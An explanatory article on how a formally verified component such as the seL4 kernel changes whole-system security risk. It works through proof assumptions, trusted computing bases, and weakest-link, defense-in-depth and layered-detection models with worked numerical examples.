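# Weakest-link and defense-in-depth models of how a proven component changes system risk

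## What a proof of one component covers and what it leaves to trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a piece of software or hardware behaves as a written description requires. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that its statement mentions, including those nobody has thought to try. Proofs have usually taken a lot of work. The first proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of program code, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*. Because of this effort, engineers prove one or a few parts of a system and leave the rest unchanged.

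Attackers can choose which part of a system to attack, so the value of a proof about one part is partly a matter of security economics, the study of what attack and defence cost and who bears the cost. To judge how much safer a proven component makes the whole system, one has to know exactly which failures the proof rules out. It rules out fewer than the word "proof" suggests in ordinary speech.

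### Specification, model and checked proof

A proof that software is correct shows only that it conforms to its specification, the formal statement of what the component must do. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the contrived example of a function called "inc". It should add one to a number, but its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number. A version that subtracts one meets this specification, so it is provably correct.

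A proof can also miss what users care about when the specification looks reasonable. Several people have published proofs that a function for padding a line of text to a given width outputs the right number of characters. But users probably care about how wide the line looks on the screen, and a letter with several marks can count as several characters while taking up one place. Nobody proved that the width on the screen is right, partly because that width is much harder to express in logic.

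The proof must be about something mathematical, but a running computer is a physical object, so the prover writes a formal model, a mathematical description of how the program (and as much of the machine as matters) behaves. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a mechanised and logically sound deductive argument that establishes properties of such a model. They count even very detailed models as idealisations, including those that follow a compiled program instruction by instruction.

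A proof is "mechanised" when a fairly small program, called a proof checker, checks each step. A person, or lately an AI agent, writes the proof. If the checker accepts it, the writer's skill and honesty do not matter, so even enormous proofs are usable. OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, has an AI agent write proofs about open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put a typical one of these proofs at about 600,000 lines, which need essentially no human review.

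A proven component is a part of a system with a machine-checked proof that a formal model of it meets a stated specification. Each part of that definition matters, as an example from Lim and colleagues shows. They wrote a small library with three functions that open a piece of data, read from it and close it. They also wrote a typical fuzz harness, a short program that testers use to feed a library random bytes. This harness opens the data, reads from it once and closes it. OSS-Verify takes such a harness as the specification and turns it into a theorem that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes, and in this example the theorem is true.

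The library still has a memory bug. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left to read. If a program reads 40 of 64 bytes of data and then requests 40 more, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. Any ordinary program that reads in chunks will trigger this bug. The proof doesn't cover this case because its harness reads only once. Lim and colleagues built the library to make their point, so the bug doesn't come from real software, but it is realistic.

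### The verification boundary and the trusted computing base

Few projects prove all of their own code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term verification boundary for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. This boundary can fall within a single product. Developers generate the cryptographic library HACL\* from 245,000 lines of verified source. Bhargavan (2026), who works on the library, notes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it also contains 1,800 lines of helper code that the proofs don't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar gap in lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents wrote and proved. Its proofs cover compression and decompression but not the module that reads an archive's headers.

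The boundary also moves. Editing a verified file can void its proof, so Bhargavan's team reruns the proofs on every change before accepting it.

A user has to trust more than the unproven code. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, such as the compiler, the runtime (the support code a program needs while it runs), the hardware and the proof checker. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term slightly differently in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as all the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. That definition includes an operating-system kernel whether or not anyone has verified it. Verification researchers exclude a proven part, reasoning that nobody has to trust what has been proved, and include the tools that the proof depends on.

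Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base. The seL4 team proved its C code correct, but a computer runs the binary that a compiler produces from that code, and the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably buggy. So the team added a tool that proves, for the processor types it supports, that the binary behaves as the main proof assumes the C code does. Heiser describes this as taking the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

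Much remains in the trusted computing base after a component is proven. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project's own plain-language list, includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code for the kernel, and the hardware. It also includes the proof checker, but as less of a concern than the other items. For OSS-Verify, Lim and colleagues count the theorem statements and their harnesses, the formal model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker and the machine it runs on. A project can shrink its trusted computing base but cannot eliminate it, because some physical device always has to work.

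### A proof is about a model, a security claim is about the world

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements from empirical ones, which they call "inductive", following Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. A deductive statement is about abstractions and follows logically from axioms. An empirical statement rests on observation, and a new observation can overturn it. A proof can establish only deductive statements, such as "In this model, no program can read another program's memory", and not empirical ones, such as "This server will not leak its key".

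No attack can refute a sound proof about a model of a system. Row-hammer, for example, is an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory without writing to them, by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. If someone uses it to break into a machine with a verified kernel, the theorem about the model is still true, even though the machine has been compromised.

Murray and van Oorschot's more detailed example is Spectre, an attack on processors that became public in January 2018. Two lines of code might check whether an index lies within a list and read the list only if it does. One could model the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and prove that these lines disturb only the parts of the cache that belong to the program's own variables. The deduction would be valid, but modern processors carry out the read speculatively, before the check has finished, and this can disturb other parts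 of the cache. Researchers could add speculation to the model, but they would have no guarantee that next year's processors lack some other exotic feature that should also be in the model.

Proofs are still useful despite these limits. Engineers routinely use models to reason about the world, and their reasoning is as good as the match between the two. That match can be tested. Fox and Myreen, for example, extensively checked their widely used formal model of ARM processors against real chips. Such testing carries the usual uncertainty of empirical work, and the proof checker doesn't verify the match.

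A proof can support the claim that a system is secure against an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation, so long as the model fits. Murray and van Oorschot think most non-experts take "secure" to mean that the system withstands every possible attack, which a proof cannot support.

### Three kinds of assumption

An assumption is a condition on the environment, the hardware or the attacker's powers that the proof relies on but does not establish. Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into three kinds, which differ in who, if anyone, can make them true.

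*Environmental assumptions* are conditions that the system's operator controls. seL4's information-flow proof shows that programs in separate partitions cannot pass information to one another through the storage that the model describes. The proof holds only if the operator turns off the delivery of device interrupts to applications, because the kernel does not keep one partition's interrupts apart from another's. Without interrupts, the software that runs a network card must keep checking whether the card has anything for it. This is a severe drawback for many systems. If the operator leaves interrupts on, the theorem no longer applies, even though the kernel is the same. A weaker theorem, about memory alone, might well be true in that case, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it.

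*Expectations about the attacker* concern what the adversary can do and see, which the operator does not control. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on ARMv7 processors cannot learn one another's secrets. An attacker in the proof's model can observe only registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state, and so cannot measure time. Attackers on real machines often can, and how long an operation takes may reveal something about the data it worked on. seL4's confidentiality proof has the same gap. It requires that the hardware model include every channel through which information might leak, but the project's page says, "We know this not to be the case." According to Heiser, work on timing is in progress. Murray and van Oorschot also see a moral hazard, since a prover who is stuck can always complete the proof by assuming a weaker attacker.

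*Domain hypotheses* are assumed facts about the world that neither the operator nor the attacker chooses. The standard example is that a memory cell changes only when some program writes to it. This hypothesis is so natural that it usually goes unstated in the model, but row-hammer violates it.

Murray and van Oorschot doubt that a guarantee loses all its value when one of its many assumptions fails, at least in a large verification effort, but they know of no way to measure how much remains. This makes it hard to quantify the benefit of any particular proof, whichever view of system risk one takes.

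### An example system and its attack routes

One example is a service that accepts files from strangers and holds a secret key that an attacker wants. A file parser converts each upload into data that the rest of the service can use. An isolation kernel, such as seL4, which is already in commercial use, keeps the programs on the machine apart so that the parser cannot read the memory of the program that holds the key. An administrator can log in remotely to maintain the service, and the service installs updates from a software supplier.

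An attack route is a sequence of steps that an attacker must complete to get from outside the system to the goal. On a route through the files, the attacker uploads a malformed file that exploits a bug in the parser, takes control of the parser, breaks through the isolation kernel, and reads the key. On a route through the login, the attacker tricks the administrator into revealing a password, logs in, and copies the key with the administrator's rights. On a route through the supplier, the attacker breaks into the supplier's network, hides malicious code in an update, waits for the service to install it, and lets the code send out the key.

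Now suppose someone proves the kernel correct. An attacker who controls the parser can no longer break through the kernel by exploiting a bug in the proven code, but might still do so using Row-hammer or a mistake in the start-up code, since the proof covers neither. The routes through the administrator and the supplier are as open as before, because neither involved breaking the kernel.

That depends on the layout, though. A common step is one that every attack route must include, and breaking the kernel's isolation is not one in the service as described. The designers could change this by confining the administrator's session and the supplier's updates, like the parser, to their own compartments with no access to the key. Breaking the kernel's isolation would then be a common step in all the routes above, provided that the supplier does not also deliver the kernel or the program that holds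 the key. The same proof would protect the key against many more attackers in this layout than in the current one.

There are four views of how proving one component affects the risk to the whole system, and some of them are compatible, since a proof could make attacks harder and also make people careless. In the weakest-link view, a system is only as secure as its easiest attack route, so attackers facing a proven kernel go after the administrator's password instead, and the risk merely moves. In the defense-in-depth view, attackers have to defeat several protections in turn, so a proven part increases the total effort an attack takes. A third view is that the proof helps defenders, who can monitor a short list of remaining assumptions more easily than all the code the proof covers. The most sceptical view is that proofs create false confidence, because people either believe the proof protects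 more than it does or rely on it and take less care elsewhere.

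## The weakest-link view: the attacker takes the cheapest route left

Proving the kernel in the example service doesn't change how hard it is to trick the administrator out of a password. If tricking the administrator was already easier than attacking through the files, the proof makes no difference to the attacker. If it was harder, the attacker switches to it, and the attack takes that much more effort.

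This argument is hard to dismiss because it rests on few assumptions. Even if the theorem is true, the model fits the machine and nobody grows careless, the conclusion follows as long as attackers can choose their route and the remaining routes are not much harder than the one that was closed. Attackers do seem to choose their routes. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how criminals who send spam and run phishing sites from hijacked computers gather at the most irresponsible internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. Fraudsters also switched routes when British banks replaced signatures with PINs on card payments.

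### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group no matter who pays for them. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers several people whose efforts together determine whether a system works. It distinguishes three rules for combining their efforts and illustrates them with the defense of a city.

- **Total effort:** reliability depends on the sum of the efforts. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the builders' work added together.
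- **Weakest link:** reliability depends on the smallest effort. The wall varies in height, and what counts is its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** reliability depends on the largest effort. The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

For two people with efforts x₁ and x₂, reliability therefore depends on x₁ + x₂, min(x₁, x₂) or max(x₁, x₂). *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) applies the same rules to computer networks, using the average instead of the sum. One weak password can let an attacker into an organisation's whole network, so the network's security depends on the minimum effort. A document that a censor wants to suppress stays public as long as one computer still serves it, so its availability depends on the maximum effort.

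A proof raises one number in such a set. Under the total-effort rule, the sum rises by the same amount whichever number that is, but under the weakest-link rule, the result changes only if that number was the lowest. Much of the disagreement about proven components is about which rule fits the system.

Real systems combine these rules. Anderson (2020), in the *Economics* chapter of *Security Engineering*, finds all three in software: one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, testing may depend on the sum of everyone's work, and a good security architect can make a difference alone. The rule can also change as parts get stronger. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers that exchange messages. Protecting the exchange is a weakest-link problem until both computers are secure enough. The attacker may then target the lines between them instead, and has to cut every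 one to stop the exchange.

Varian's weakest-link model takes the minimum of the defenders' efforts, while the weakest-link model of a system takes the minimum cost across attack routes. His results still bear on who would pay for a proof. Under his weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort in the group, so reliability settles at the level preferred by whoever has the lowest benefit-cost ratio. A team that proves its component while its neighbours change nothing is therefore wasting its money. Adding people makes reliability worse if their costs differ, because any newcomer may have a higher cost of effort than everyone else.

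Grossklags and colleagues show that such cooperation is fragile. If each of N owners has a probability ε of investing nothing, the lowest investment is zero with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With 100 owners and a 1% chance each, that is 63%. In their game, even the slightest rumour of a defector can lead everyone to stop protecting the network and insure themselves instead, for example by keeping good backups. Backups reduce the loss from an attack but don't prevent it.

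### What closing one route gains

Suppose a system has n attack routes with prices c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ. The attacker takes the cheapest route and pays c₁. If a proof closes that route, the attacker pays c₂, so the price of an attack rises by c₂ − c₁. If the proof closes any other route, the attacker still pays c₁. To raise the price to cₖ₊₁, the defender has to close the k cheapest routes.

Suppose an attacker would have to spend $20,000 to get into the example service through the administrator's login, $60,000 through the files or $200,000 through the software supplier. Proving the kernel gains nothing, because the attacker can still get in through the login for $20,000. If the files route cost $20,000 and the login $22,000, the proof would raise the attacker's lowest cost by $2,000, however much work the proof took.

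That is the gain when a proof closes its route completely. Proofs seldom do, because an attack such as Rowhammer may still work. If the remaining attack on that route costs r, the attacker pays the smaller of r and c₂, so the gain is min(r, c₂) − c₁. A component may also lie on several routes. Closing them all raises the attacker's cost to that of the cheapest route that avoids the component. If every route runs through the component, the weakest-link argument doesn't apply.

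Attackers may also move to a different system. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected machines. A spammer, for example, can use anyone's computer. A proof that makes one machine better protected than its neighbours therefore helps its owner a lot, but the attacker compromises the neighbours instead. An attacker who wants one particular key is less likely to switch to another system.

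The benefit of closing one route therefore depends on how much harder the next one is, and there is little evidence on that. Anderson recounts a debate about patching in which Eric Rescorla argued that removing one bug hardly changes the odds that an attacker will find another. If he is right, the next bug is about as easy to find as the last, and fixing bugs one at a time is nearly pointless. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate at which people disclosed new vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system, fell over six years, which suggests that its bugs were getting scarcer. This evidence concerns bugs within one body of software, so it reveals little about how the difficulty of exploiting a kernel bug compares with that of stealing a password.

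### Böhme and Moore's model with its own numbers

Böhme and Moore model the weakest-link argument as a game played in rounds. A defender owns an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5%, or $50,000, each round. The attacker has 25 possible routes. The cheapest costs $15,000 to use, and each one after that costs $1,000 more. A successful attack takes $25,000 from the defender. In each round the defender chooses which routes to close, and the attacker then uses the cheapest open route if the attack would be profitable.

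Closing a route costs the defender $1,000 a round. Defenses also interfere with one another, so each pair adds another $100 (an interdependence of 0.1). In thousands of dollars, k defenses cost k + 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2. The results below, also in thousands of dollars per round, assume the defender knows all the prices.

| Defenses | Their cost | Cheapest open route | Loss to attack | What the defender keeps |
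|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 25 | 25 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 16.5 | 26 | 0 | 33.5 |

A proof that closes the cheapest route is the first defense in this table. It lowers the attacker's profit from $10,000 to $9,000, so the attacker still attacks. The defender loses the same $25,000 as before, plus the $1,000 spent on the defense. Each of the next nine defenses also costs the defender money without stopping the attack. After ten, the cheapest open route costs the attacker exactly what it yields, and an attacker who breaks even still goes ahead, so the attacks end only with the eleventh defense.

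So a proof can have value even in this model, depending on how many defenses are already in place. The same proof loses the defender $1,000 as the first defense and earns $23,000 as the eleventh. A defender who can afford only five defenses should buy none.

The prices are illustrative, and the result depends largely on the even $1,000 steps between them. If the second route had cost $26,000, one defense would have been enough.

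### Uncertainty, and the case for waiting

Defenders seldom know which route is cheapest, so in Böhme and Moore's model the defender knows only the expected cost of each attack, while the attacker knows the true cost. The true costs follow a bell curve around the expected ones, and the level of uncertainty is the standard deviation of that curve, in thousands of dollars.

They compare a defender who must choose all defenses at the start with one who can add more after seeing which attacks succeed. The return in the table is the loss avoided minus the spending, as a share of the spending.

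| Uncertainty | Choosing once: defenses | Rounds with an attack | Return | Adding later: defenses at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty, the defender who chooses once buys a twelfth defense in case one of the supposedly expensive routes turns out to be cheap. With more uncertainty, this defender gives up. At an uncertainty level of 4, twelve defenses would still cost $18,600 a round, but the chance that every open route is too expensive to attack falls to about a third. Saving $25,000 a third of the time is worth less than half of what the defenses cost.

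The defender who can add defenses later does much better, because each attack reveals the cheapest open route. That information costs $25,000 once, while a mistaken defense costs money in every round. The eleventh defense, for example, adds $2,000 a round, or $50,000 over 25 rounds. Leaving some routes open, seeing which one the attacker uses and then defending it can therefore save money. Böhme and Moore suggest that some of the breaches in the news are side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures.

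For someone deciding whether to prove a component, this objection is more practical than the claim that risk moves. It implies waiting to prove the kernel until attackers have shown that it is the cheapest way in.

Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, list four conditions under which such underinvestment can be rational. The defender must be able to respond after an attack, be unsure which threats attackers can best exploit, be able to survive a successful attack, and face fairly small one-off costs for changing the defenses.

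Proofs fit some of these conditions badly. If a defender waited for a break-in before starting a proof as laborious as seL4's, they would go unprotected for a long time. Such a proof is also a large one-off cost. When Böhme and Moore add such costs to their model, a moderately uncertain defender buys more protection at the start than in the model without them.

The condition about survival matters most for the example service. In the model, an attack takes 2.5% of the asset, and the rest keeps earning money in the next round. But a thief who copies a secret key once has all of it. An attack that destroyed the whole $1 million asset would wipe out twenty rounds of earnings, and the defender would learn which route was cheapest only when there was nothing left to protect. Such a defender has to guess in advance which routes might plausibly be profitable for an attacker and close them all.

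Waiting can also benefit the defender while harming everyone else. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, but they accept that harm to others might justify public intervention.

Defenders can also change attack prices before release. Heitzenrater and colleagues add design reviews and code tests to the model, which reduce the defender's uncertainty and widen the steps between attack prices. In their formula the step, in thousands of dollars, is the square root of 1 + αi + βj, where i and j are the numbers of reviews and tests, and α and β measure how well each works. With their values of 0.6 and 0.3, three reviews and four tests double the step to $2,000. If the defender knows the prices, six defenses costing $7,500 a round then end the attacks, instead of eleven costing $16,500. They chose the formula for its diminishing returns rather than fitting it to data, so the exact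 saving means little. But the model shows why work that makes many routes more expensive can be worth more than a proof that closes one.

### Testing the premises

The model's stark results rest on several simplifications. Relaxing them doesn't always favour the proof.

One assumption is that *defenses never fail*. If each of the eleven defenses instead has a 5% chance of failing in any round, independently of the others, all eleven hold in only 57% of rounds. A failure reopens the route that the defense closed, so the defender keeps about $22,700 a round on average, less than the $25,000 available with no defenses. The full set is worth buying only if each defense fails less than about 4% of the time. The weakest-link model therefore gives a reason to use proofs, because a defender who has to close many routes needs very reliable defenses, and a proof whose assumptions hold is more reliable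 than most.

The model also assumes that *every route yields the same loot*. Attackers care about profit, which depends on what a route yields as well as what it costs. Suppose the cheapest route costs $15,000 and yields $100,000, the next costs $16,000 and yields $25,000, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Closing the first route then raises the price of an attack by only $1,000 but cuts the defender's loss by three-quarters. Fultz and Grossklags, in *Blue versus Red*, treat the attacker's gain and the defender's loss as equal for simplicity but expect them to differ in practice. If they do differ, a proof that closes one route could make things worse by pushing the attacker to another that is slightly less profitable but does far more damage.

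A third premise is that *search is free*. The model's attacker knows all 25 prices, while a real one has to find the next route before using it. With one route closed, the attacker's profit is $9,000 before any search, so a single proof would end the attacks if finding another route cost more than that. The cost of search depends on who is attacking. Anderson says that dozens of vulnerabilities appear each year in the ready-made kits that criminals use. Someone with such a kit hardly needs to search. But Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio object that criminals who attack millions of people at once cannot look for each person's weakest link.

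The last premise is that *attackers are alike*, but some face risks that others don't. In Fultz and Grossklags's model, an attacker may have to pay a fine, and doesn't attack if the expected fine exceeds the loot, whatever the defender does. In Böhme and Moore's game, an expected fine of $8,000 would add that much to the cost of every route, so three defenses would be enough instead of eleven. An attacker beyond the reach of the law would still face the original costs.

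Attackers also differ in what they can gain, perhaps because some know better buyers for stolen data. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between $10,000 and $30,000. When the cheapest route costs $15,000, 75% of them can profit from an attack. A proof that raises the price to $16,000 reduces that share to 70%. If one such attacker arrives each round and a successful attack still costs the defender $25,000, the proof saves $1,250 a round on average and costs $1,000, so it pays for itself without any other defense. The second and third defenses also pay for themselves, but the fourth costs more than it saves, and the eleventh no longer brings a sudden reward. The all-or-nothing result therefore depends on all attackers giving up at the same price. When they differ, a small rise in the price of the cheapest route deters a few of them, unless no attacker's gain lies between the old price and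 the new one.

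## The defense-in-depth view: a proven part can raise the cost of every route

Most attack routes take several steps, and the attacker has to put effort into each one, but the weakest-link argument uses a single measure of effort for the whole route. Routes can also share a step, and a proof that makes the shared step harder makes all of those routes harder.

Someone who favors defense in depth can agree that attackers take the easiest route, but disputes that there is always an easy route around the proven component. Whether there is one depends on how the designers have laid out the system.

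### Adding up the steps

Suppose every step in an attack costs money. A route costs the sum of its steps, and the attacker takes the cheapest route. In the example service, with new invented costs, exploiting a flaw in the file parser costs $30,000 and escaping the kernel's isolation costs $50,000, so the route through the files costs $80,000. The route through the administrator costs $100,000, and the one through the software supplier costs $150,000.

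Someone then proves the kernel correct. An attacker can now escape only by breaking one of the proof's assumptions, for example with Rowhammer, and that costs 150.

In the current layout, only the files route includes the kernel escape. The earlier redesign also confines the administrator's session and the supplier's updates, which adds the kernel escape to the other two routes.

| Layout | Kernel | Files | Administrator | Supplier | Attacker pays |
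|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Unproven | 30 + 50 = 80 | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Current | Proven | 30 + 150 = 180 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Redesigned | Unproven | 30 + 50 = 80 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 150 + 50 = 200 | 80 |
| Redesigned | Proven | 30 + 150 = 180 | 100 + 150 = 250 | 150 + 150 = 300 | 180 |

In the current layout, the proof raises the cost of the files route by 100 but raises the attacker's cost by only 20, because the attacker switches to the administrator. Combining the proof with the redesigned layout raises the attacker's cost by the full 100. The redesign alone adds nothing, since the attacker can still get in through the files at a cost of 80.

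As in the weakest-link calculation, the gain can't exceed the difference between the attacker's current cost and the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the component. If no route avoids it, the gain is Δ, the full amount the proof adds to the cost of defeating the component.

Δ depends on how hard the proof's assumptions are to break. If row-hammer cost 60 instead of 150, Δ would be 10, and the gain from the proof would be 10 in either layout. Rebuilding a system around a proven component is worthwhile only if the remaining attacks on that component are expensive.

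Such a redesign doesn't require anyone to verify the rest of the software. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that the kernel's integrity property stops untrusted code from harming trusted code in a separate compartment. A buffer overflow in an audio driver might stop the sound, but the critical components would keep running. In a conventional operating system, one faulty application or library can expose the whole machine to an attack over the network. Engineers used seL4 to confine untrusted code this way in trials for HACMS, a US military research programme on hardened vehicles.

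This works only if the engineers set the system up correctly, because one convenient maintenance feature can undo most of what the proof and the redesign achieved. Suppose the administrator can install a different kernel. An attacker with the administrator's password then doesn't need to escape the proven one, so that route costs 100 again and the attacker's minimum cost falls from 180 to 100. If the supplier delivers the kernel along with its other updates, the minimum is 150.

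Adding the costs can also overstate the total, because one step may make another easier. Someone who has taken over the administrator's account might learn which memory chips the machine uses, and so which row-hammer technique to try.

### Hoepman's objection to the chain

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman argues that properly designed secure systems are never built as chains, which break when any link breaks. Engineers over-design them, as they do planes, which can still land after an engine fails. A house may have locks on all its doors and windows and a burglar alarm. A burglar who gets through the weakest lock still has to deal with the alarm, so Hoepman rates the house's security as the combined strength of the weakest lock and the alarm.

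That is the same sum as in the redesigned service, with the alarm in place of the kernel. The burglar chooses among the locks, so the weakest-link rule applies to them, and a better lock on the front door may be useless. The alarm adds to the effort of getting past any lock, so a better alarm helps whichever one the burglar picks.

In Hoepman's example of an electronic purse on a smart card, an attacker who breaks the card can raise its balance illegally. But the system records every transaction, so its software can detect when more has been spent from the card than it should hold and blacklist its number. Card readers then reject it. The blacklist reduces what the attacker gains by breaking the card, even though the card is no harder to break. To a thief who compares gains with costs, the smaller gain matters just as much as added difficulty would.

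The objection is weakest in its assumption that systems are "properly designed". Hoepman gives examples of layered systems but no evidence of how common they are, and the example service isn't layered in its current layout. He suggests replacing the chain metaphor with a wall that attackers shoot at, where one hole is sometimes big enough to crawl through but usually isn't. Someone still has to find out how big a hole each failure makes. His objection is therefore more convincing as advice to designers than as a description of existing systems.

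### Attackers who need many victims

The attacker so far has wanted one particular key, but Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio consider criminals who attack large numbers of people for money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts by noting that most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if one weak link is enough to ruin them. They propose that a criminal who attacks en masse faces the sum of everyone's efforts to protect themselves. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

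Herley takes the argument further in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. He points out that two billion internet users can't each face an attacker who keeps trying until something works, because there are nowhere near enough attackers. Even two million attackers would have 1,000 users each. The traditional model assumes such a persistent attacker, so under it a defender who blocks all attacks but one is no better off than one who blocks none, and almost every individual protection has a value of zero.

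Attackers who want money also need their average gain per attack, counting failures, to exceed their average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Herley calls an attack scalable if adding victims costs little, as with phishing emails sent to everyone. Other attacks require work on each victim, so the attacker has to find victims who yield more than that work costs. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else.

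This changes the value of a proof. Suppose 1,000 companies run the example service in its current layout, and each company's key is worth 5 to a thief (again in thousands of dollars). A thief can develop the parser exploit and the kernel escape once, for 80, then reuse them against every company at almost no extra cost and collect 5,000. Tricking the administrators costs 100 per company, so nobody would do it to gain 5. Tricking the administrator is therefore not this thief's next-cheapest route, even though it is in the weakest-link calculation for a single company.

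The proof now ends the mass attack only if breaking its assumptions takes work at each company and no cheap shared route remains. If the thief must tune a row-hammer attack to each company's memory chips at 150 a time, the files route costs more than it earns. If every copy of the kernel has the same mistake in its unproven start-up code, the thief pays perhaps 180 once for the whole route and still collects 5,000. If all 1,000 companies share one supplier, a single malicious update reaches them all for 150, so the thief attacks through the supplier instead.

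Herley's account of stolen bank passwords shows that a step shared by different attacks can lie outside the software. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule can handle only one or two transactions before the transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft, no matter how easily thieves get the passwords.

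Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money, and it applies much more strongly to some victims than to others. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that attackers who put effort into each victim need victims whose value is visibly above average. A service known to hold a very valuable key fits that description, so its owner should assume that someone will examine each route individually. More owners would have to assume this if such examinations took little effort.

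### Repeated attempts against several layers

Nobody knows the real costs of most attack steps, so some researchers work with the probability that a defense fails instead. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n defenses, each of which fails against any given attempt with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through all of them. If the attempts are independent and there are N of them, the probability of at least one success is

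L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

When L is small, N is approximately L/pⁿ, so the number of attempts the target can withstand grows exponentially with the number of defenses. Ten poor defenses, each of which fails 43% of the time, keep the chance of a breach to about 0.1% against five attempts, and 27 such defenses do the same against five million.

In this model, a proof makes one layer much stronger. If the proof lowers that layer's chance of failure from 43% to 1%, the target can withstand 43 times as many attempts at the same risk. Adding four or five ordinary layers would have about the same effect.

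But Lohn also considers an attacker who learns, and who can get past a defense every time after getting past it once. Suppose there are two defenses, each with a 2% chance of failing. An attacker who has to beat both in the same attempt needs 2,500 attempts on average, while one who can keep the progress made against each defense needs only about 100. The difficulties of the layers then add up, as in the route model, instead of multiplying.

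A patient attacker who keeps all progress will eventually get through any number of such layers, so the defender has to catch the attacker first. Lohn gives an example with 15 defenses that each take 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. When defenders detect an attacker, they repair everything the attacker has broken. The chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defenses, the attempts needed for each, or the detection rate reduces that chance to roughly one in 100 million. Lohn's numbers are illustrative and not estimated from real attacks, but they show how much a layered defense gains from detection.

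A fixed chance of failure per attempt suits a spam filter better than a proven kernel. If all the assumptions of the kernel's proof hold, no attempt to exploit the proven code will succeed. If one of them is false in a way that an attacker can use, the same attack may work every time. The defender doesn't know which of these situations applies, and that uncertainty calls for a different calculation.

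### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) provides that calculation. The work grew out of safety engineering, where the concern is accidents. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too much for anyone to claim that it has no faults. It was instead required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

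Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels usually underestimates how often both fail together, because demands that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on any given difficult demand, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or one in 10,000.

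Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. This probability is p_B, and p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly selected demand. The argument then takes three steps.

1. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. If the complex channel works or the simple channel is perfect, the reactor shuts down.
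2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect.
3. Whether the simple channel has a fault is a fixed fact about the whole channel. With p_A known, it gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, so the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

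With p_A at 0.001 and p_B at 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails in this way, and a 1% chance that the system fails on up to one demand in 1,000.

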